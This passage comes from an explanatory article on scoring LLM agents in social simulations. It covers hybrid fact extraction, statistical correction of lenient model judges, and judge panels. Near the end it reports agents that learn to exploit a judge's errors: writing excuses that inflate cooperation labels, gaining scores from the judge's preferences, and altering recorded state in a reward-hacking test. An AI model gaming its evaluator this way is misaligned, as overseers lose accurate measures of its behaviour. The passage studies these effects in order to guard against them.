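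The 2 and the 5 come from the scenario file, so a seller can't change the score by lying about what the fruit cost. If the designer also cares about courtesy, a judge can rate it separately.

A quotation proves only that somebody wrote the words, so it makes sense to require one from each side. If code rather than the game master's model controls the coins, the recorded state would also expose a seller who narrated a sale the buyer never agreed to.

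*SOTOPIA-TOM*, the test of how agents handle private information, is a real example of hybrid scoring. Three to five agents with workplace roles each know some facts that they should share and others that they should keep secret. For each fact, a GPT-5.2 judge records who disclosed it, to whom and through which channel, and cites the messages concerned. Code turns these records into four scores between 0 and 1: D for disclosing the right facts, Q for asking the right people, E for getting information early, and V for privacy violations (the number of leaks divided by the number of private facts, up to a maximum of 1). The overall score is

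[D × Q × E × (1 − V)]^(1/4).

In the paper's check of 30 transcripts, the judge, GPT-5.2, was 94.7% accurate overall. It was 99.1% accurate on disclosure but only 82.1% accurate on privacy violations, mostly because it reported a leak when an agent had merely mentioned a topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rescored 360 transcripts covering 12 combinations of model and prompting method, and its ranking of the 12 had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-5.2's. The paper describes the two rankings as identical, but a correlation of 0.92 across 12 places means that at least one combination moved two places or more. The result is still good evidence that GPT-5.2 wasn't simply favouring GPT agents, though it can't rule out mistakes that both judges make.

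Code could do more of this judge's work. The simulator routes every message and stores its recipients, so a program could check whether a message was private. The judge would then only have to decide whether the message's text revealed the secret.

Even if the judge extracts every fact correctly, someone still has to choose the scoring formula. An agent that leaks half of the private facts loses only 16% of its overall score, because 0.5^(1/4) is 0.84, while one that never asks a question gets 0. With basic prompts, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.38 overall with a violation rate of 24.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.24 with a violation rate of 1.5%. DeepSeek-R1's low violation rate is less impressive because its conversations typically ended within three rounds, but a company worried about leaks might still want to rank it above Llama 4 Maverick. The company could apply its own formula to the stored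 facts without running the judge again, which isn't possible with a single rating from 0 to 10.

Hybrid scoring also depends on which facts are listed. If "lent tools" isn't among them, Dora's cart doesn't count, just as it didn't under the flood-wall rule. The designer can add the fact later and rerun the extraction on the old transcripts, but only if someone notices it is missing.

Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain the evidence a judge needs. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested simulated family members against 32 criteria, such as how they respond to an insult or a broken promise. A judge that read the finished logs could reach a verdict in only 56% of cases. It matched people's labels on 73 of 114 passes but only 12 of 144 failures, counting "insufficient evidence" as a miss. The researchers then had a judge join the family as a character and provoke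 the relevant situations. This judge reached a verdict in 92% of cases and matched 93 of the passes and 87 of the failures. The method suits a test of whether an agent can handle conflict, but it would distort a measurement of how often conflict arises, because the judge causes some of it.

### Correcting a lenient judge

Some outcomes don't break down into checkable facts, so a judge has to label decisions as cooperative or uncooperative directly. Researchers can't check every label, but they can correct the total. Inverting the equation for the reported rate r gives the true rate p, where s and f are again the shares of cooperative and uncooperative decisions that the judge credits:

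p = (r − f) / (s − f).

To estimate s and f, people label a random sample of decisions that the judge has also labelled. Suppose they label 200 decisions and find 80 cooperative and 120 uncooperative. The judge labelled 76 of the 80 and 36 of the 120 as cooperative, so s is 0.95 and f is 0.30. If the judge labels 56% of 1,000 other decisions as cooperative, the corrected rate is (0.56 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.40.

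The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one looks, because s and f are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of decisions that only the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers that people labelled uncooperative and cooperative. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the interval here runs from about 30% to 49%. The raw rate has a much narrower interval, from 53% to 59%, but it misses the true value entirely.

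Even an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge would narrow the margin only from about 10 points to 8, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels, and here mostly from f. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labelling effort according to the judge's errors. Under their rule, this example needs labels for about twice as many uncooperative decisions as cooperative ones.

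Dividing by (s − f)² makes the interval wide when s and f are close. A judge with s = 0.96 and f = 0.75, roughly like the code judges that Jain and colleagues tested, would have an interval from about 16% to 69% with the same amount of labelling. If s equals f, the judge labels both kinds of decision as cooperative equally often, so its labels contain no information about cooperation and the formula divides by zero.

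The 200 human labels can also estimate the cooperation rate without any help from the judge, since 80 of 200 is 40%. A method called *prediction-powered inference* starts from that figure and uses the judge to refine it:

estimate = h + λ(r − r₀).

Here h is the cooperation rate that people found in the sample, r₀ is the judge's rate for the same sample, and r is its rate for the other decisions. If r is below r₀, the sample probably overstates cooperation slightly, so the estimate goes down. The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. The table compares the methods when the true rate is 40%, with approximate 95% margins.

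| Method | Lenient judge (s = 0.95, f = 0.30) | Judge like those for code (s = 0.96, f = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 56% ± 3 | 83% ± 2 |
| Judge corrected with s and f | 40% ± 10 | 40% ± 27 |
| Human labels alone | 40% ± 7 | 40% ± 7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40% ± 6 | 40% ± 7 |

With either judge, a researcher who has just labelled a random sample would do better to report the result from those human labels than the judge's corrected result. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, the correction can beat human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough, which means at least 85% accuracy for a judge that recognises both kinds of decision equally well.

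The correction is more useful when the labels come from an older set of episodes with a different cooperation rate. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case, but the correction remains valid as long as s and f haven't changed.

All of these margins assume independent decisions, but villagers in the same episode react to one another. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole episodes instead of single decisions in a *bootstrap*, which recalculates the result from many random resamples of the data.

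### Separate error rates for each agent

s and f can differ between agents, and using the same correction for all of them can then do more harm than using none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrated this with exam questions that have known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f = 0.09). It did better with Qwen's answers (s − f = 0.38).

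| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared s and f | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate s and f | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse and still produced an interval that excluded zero. Separate corrections avoided this false certainty but produced an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly but overestimated the gap between them.

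In mathematics, the difference between the judge's error rates for the two models was small enough to be chance. The models were also almost equally accurate, with a true gap of 0.3 points. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. So a small measured difference in error rates doesn't make it safe to share a correction, particularly between agents that perform almost equally well.

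Researchers also need to estimate f separately for each type of scenario, because an f measured on fruit sales may be badly wrong for flood walls. The log-reading judge that Ryu and colleagues tested, for example, matched 45% of human labels on emotional support and none on memory.

With 25 agents and five scenario types, 200 labels for each pairing of agent and scenario type would mean 25,000 labels. Few research groups can collect that many. They could label fewer pairings and make claims only about those, or replace part of the judging with code that checks facts.

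Correcting a good ranking with too few labels can also make it worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts reproduced the human order in 86% of random splits of the data, but this fell to 46% after a correction based on labels for 10% of the data. With labels for 40%, the corrected ranking was right in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw one. For Gemini 3 Flash, whose raw ranking was never right, correcting with labels for only 10% of the data raised the figure to 37%.

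### Do more judges help?

Averaging several judges' scores reduces independent errors. If one judge misses a promise, two others that notice it can outweigh the mistake. But if every judge adds a point for politeness, the average is a point higher too. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* that averaging over a jury reduces variance but doesn't remove biases that all the judges share.

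Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the judges share. Nine models from seven families answered questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong.

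On one dataset, the panel of judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two others, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Identifying the best judge takes human labels, so a researcher without them can still use a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a poor judge.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap on chatbot answers, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds didn't remove the shared errors. The paper also warns against treating every vote as a separate observation, since ten verdicts on each of 100 items are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Neither study used social simulations, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

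A majority vote can make leniency worse even when the judges' errors are independent. If three judges each credit 30% of uncooperative decisions, the majority credits about 22%, which is an improvement. But if each credits 75%, the majority credits about 84%. Letting the judges debate introduces other problems. In Song and colleagues' experiment, for example, the strict judge pulled scores down.

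Panels are probably most useful for choosing which episodes people should read. Disagreement among the judges is a good reason to check an episode, but researchers should also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts, because all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in Kohli's main test.

### When agents learn from the judge

So far, the agents have had no opportunity to adapt to the judge's errors. Choosing agents by their scores can favor those that benefit from these errors, even without any training. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of an agent that all deserve a 6, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring version will get about 7.9 on average. If that version was just lucky, its score will fall back to about 6 on new episodes, but if the judge consistently overrates its style, the same judge will score it at about 7.9 again.

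Training can even produce behaviour that exploits the judge's errors. Sun and colleagues trained a small model on ten tasks, including SOTOPIA conversations, using GPT-5-nano to score the conversations and write advice on how to improve. The model's SOTOPIA score rose from 0.277 to 0.470, compared with 0.300 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5-nano apparently also produced the final scores, so part of the gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly.

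The model learned some real skills. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 93% on a test of tracking people's false beliefs, where answers can be checked against a key. But the SOTOPIA conversations have no answer key, and an ordinary method that trained on a single number made the agents worse at keeping secrets. Adding written advice largely prevented this.

Sun and colleagues give the outcome of one example, in which an agent tries to sell something to a man called Samuel for at least $17.30. The agent fails both early in training and after 100 training steps, so a payoff rule that counts profit would give it 0 both times.

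| Dimension | Step 1 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 3 |
| Relationship | −1 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 6 |
| Believability | 7 | 7 |
| Financial | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 9 | 15 |

The total score rose by 6 points even though neither attempt ended in a sale. Some of the increase is fair, because the later agent was less rude and proposed more ways to reach a deal. The financial scores are harder to defend, since the judge scored the first failure as neutral but gave the second −2 for the value lost by not closing. This single example was chosen to illustrate the feedback, so it doesn't show how often judged scores and payoffs differ during training.

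Training can also invalidate an earlier correction. Suppose agents cooperate 40% of the time before and after training, but learn to write excuses that raise f from 0.30 to 0.60. The reported rate rises from 56% to 74%. A researcher who still uses the old f will correct the 74% to 68% and wrongly conclude that training made the agents much more cooperative. The researcher needs new human labels after training and at least one score that was not used in training, such as a payoff or the score of a judge from another model family.

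An agent that can alter the recorded state, as in Gallego's reward-hacking test, can manipulate a hybrid score as easily as a payoff rule. But if the agent can only write text and code checks its balance, it won't benefit from causing an extractor to report that it received 3 coins when it didn't.

### Matching the method to the purpose

| Purpose | Main score | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Compare agents on prices, catches or moves | Fixed payoff rule | Audit of action mapping and invalid actions |
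| Compare agents on outcomes that occur only in free text but can be stated as facts | Hybrid scoring | Human check of each type of fact |
| Rate believability, relationships or story quality | Model judge | Human ratings for each agent and type of scenario |
| Explore a new simulation | Model judge | Reading a sample of transcripts |
| Train or select agents | Payoff or hybrid score where possible | A score kept out of training |

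It is usually worth redesigning a contest's scenarios so that the simulation records the important outcomes in its state, but in a study of how gossip spreads, the same redesign could remove the behaviour the researchers want to observe.

### What to report

Readers can judge a ranking only if they know what produced it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that starts by asking whether a model evaluated other models' output or annotated existing text. Simulation papers should also say whether a model extracted facts or valued them. A useful report would include:

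- **The judge and its instructions:** the exact model version and settings, the full rubric, what the judge could read, and whether it scored episodes singly or in batches.
- **Agreement for each agent and type of scenario:** s and f for yes-or-no labels, or the average error and correlation for ratings, with intervals and the number of human labels. Fiedler also recommends reporting how much s − f differs between the models under comparison.
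- **Raw and corrected results:** the correction used, whether agents shared error rates, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include.
- **Anchor-set results:** scores for the same fixed transcripts at the start and end of the study, and after any change of judge or rubric.
- **The ranking with and without judged components:** both lists, as in CrucibleBench.
- **Both scores wherever a payoff exists:** the payoff and the judged score for every episode, along with the transcripts and scoring code, so that others can compare the two methods directly.

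If s − f is small or varies a lot between agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result. A contest organiser could then publish groups of agents that the scores can't separate, instead of a full ranking.
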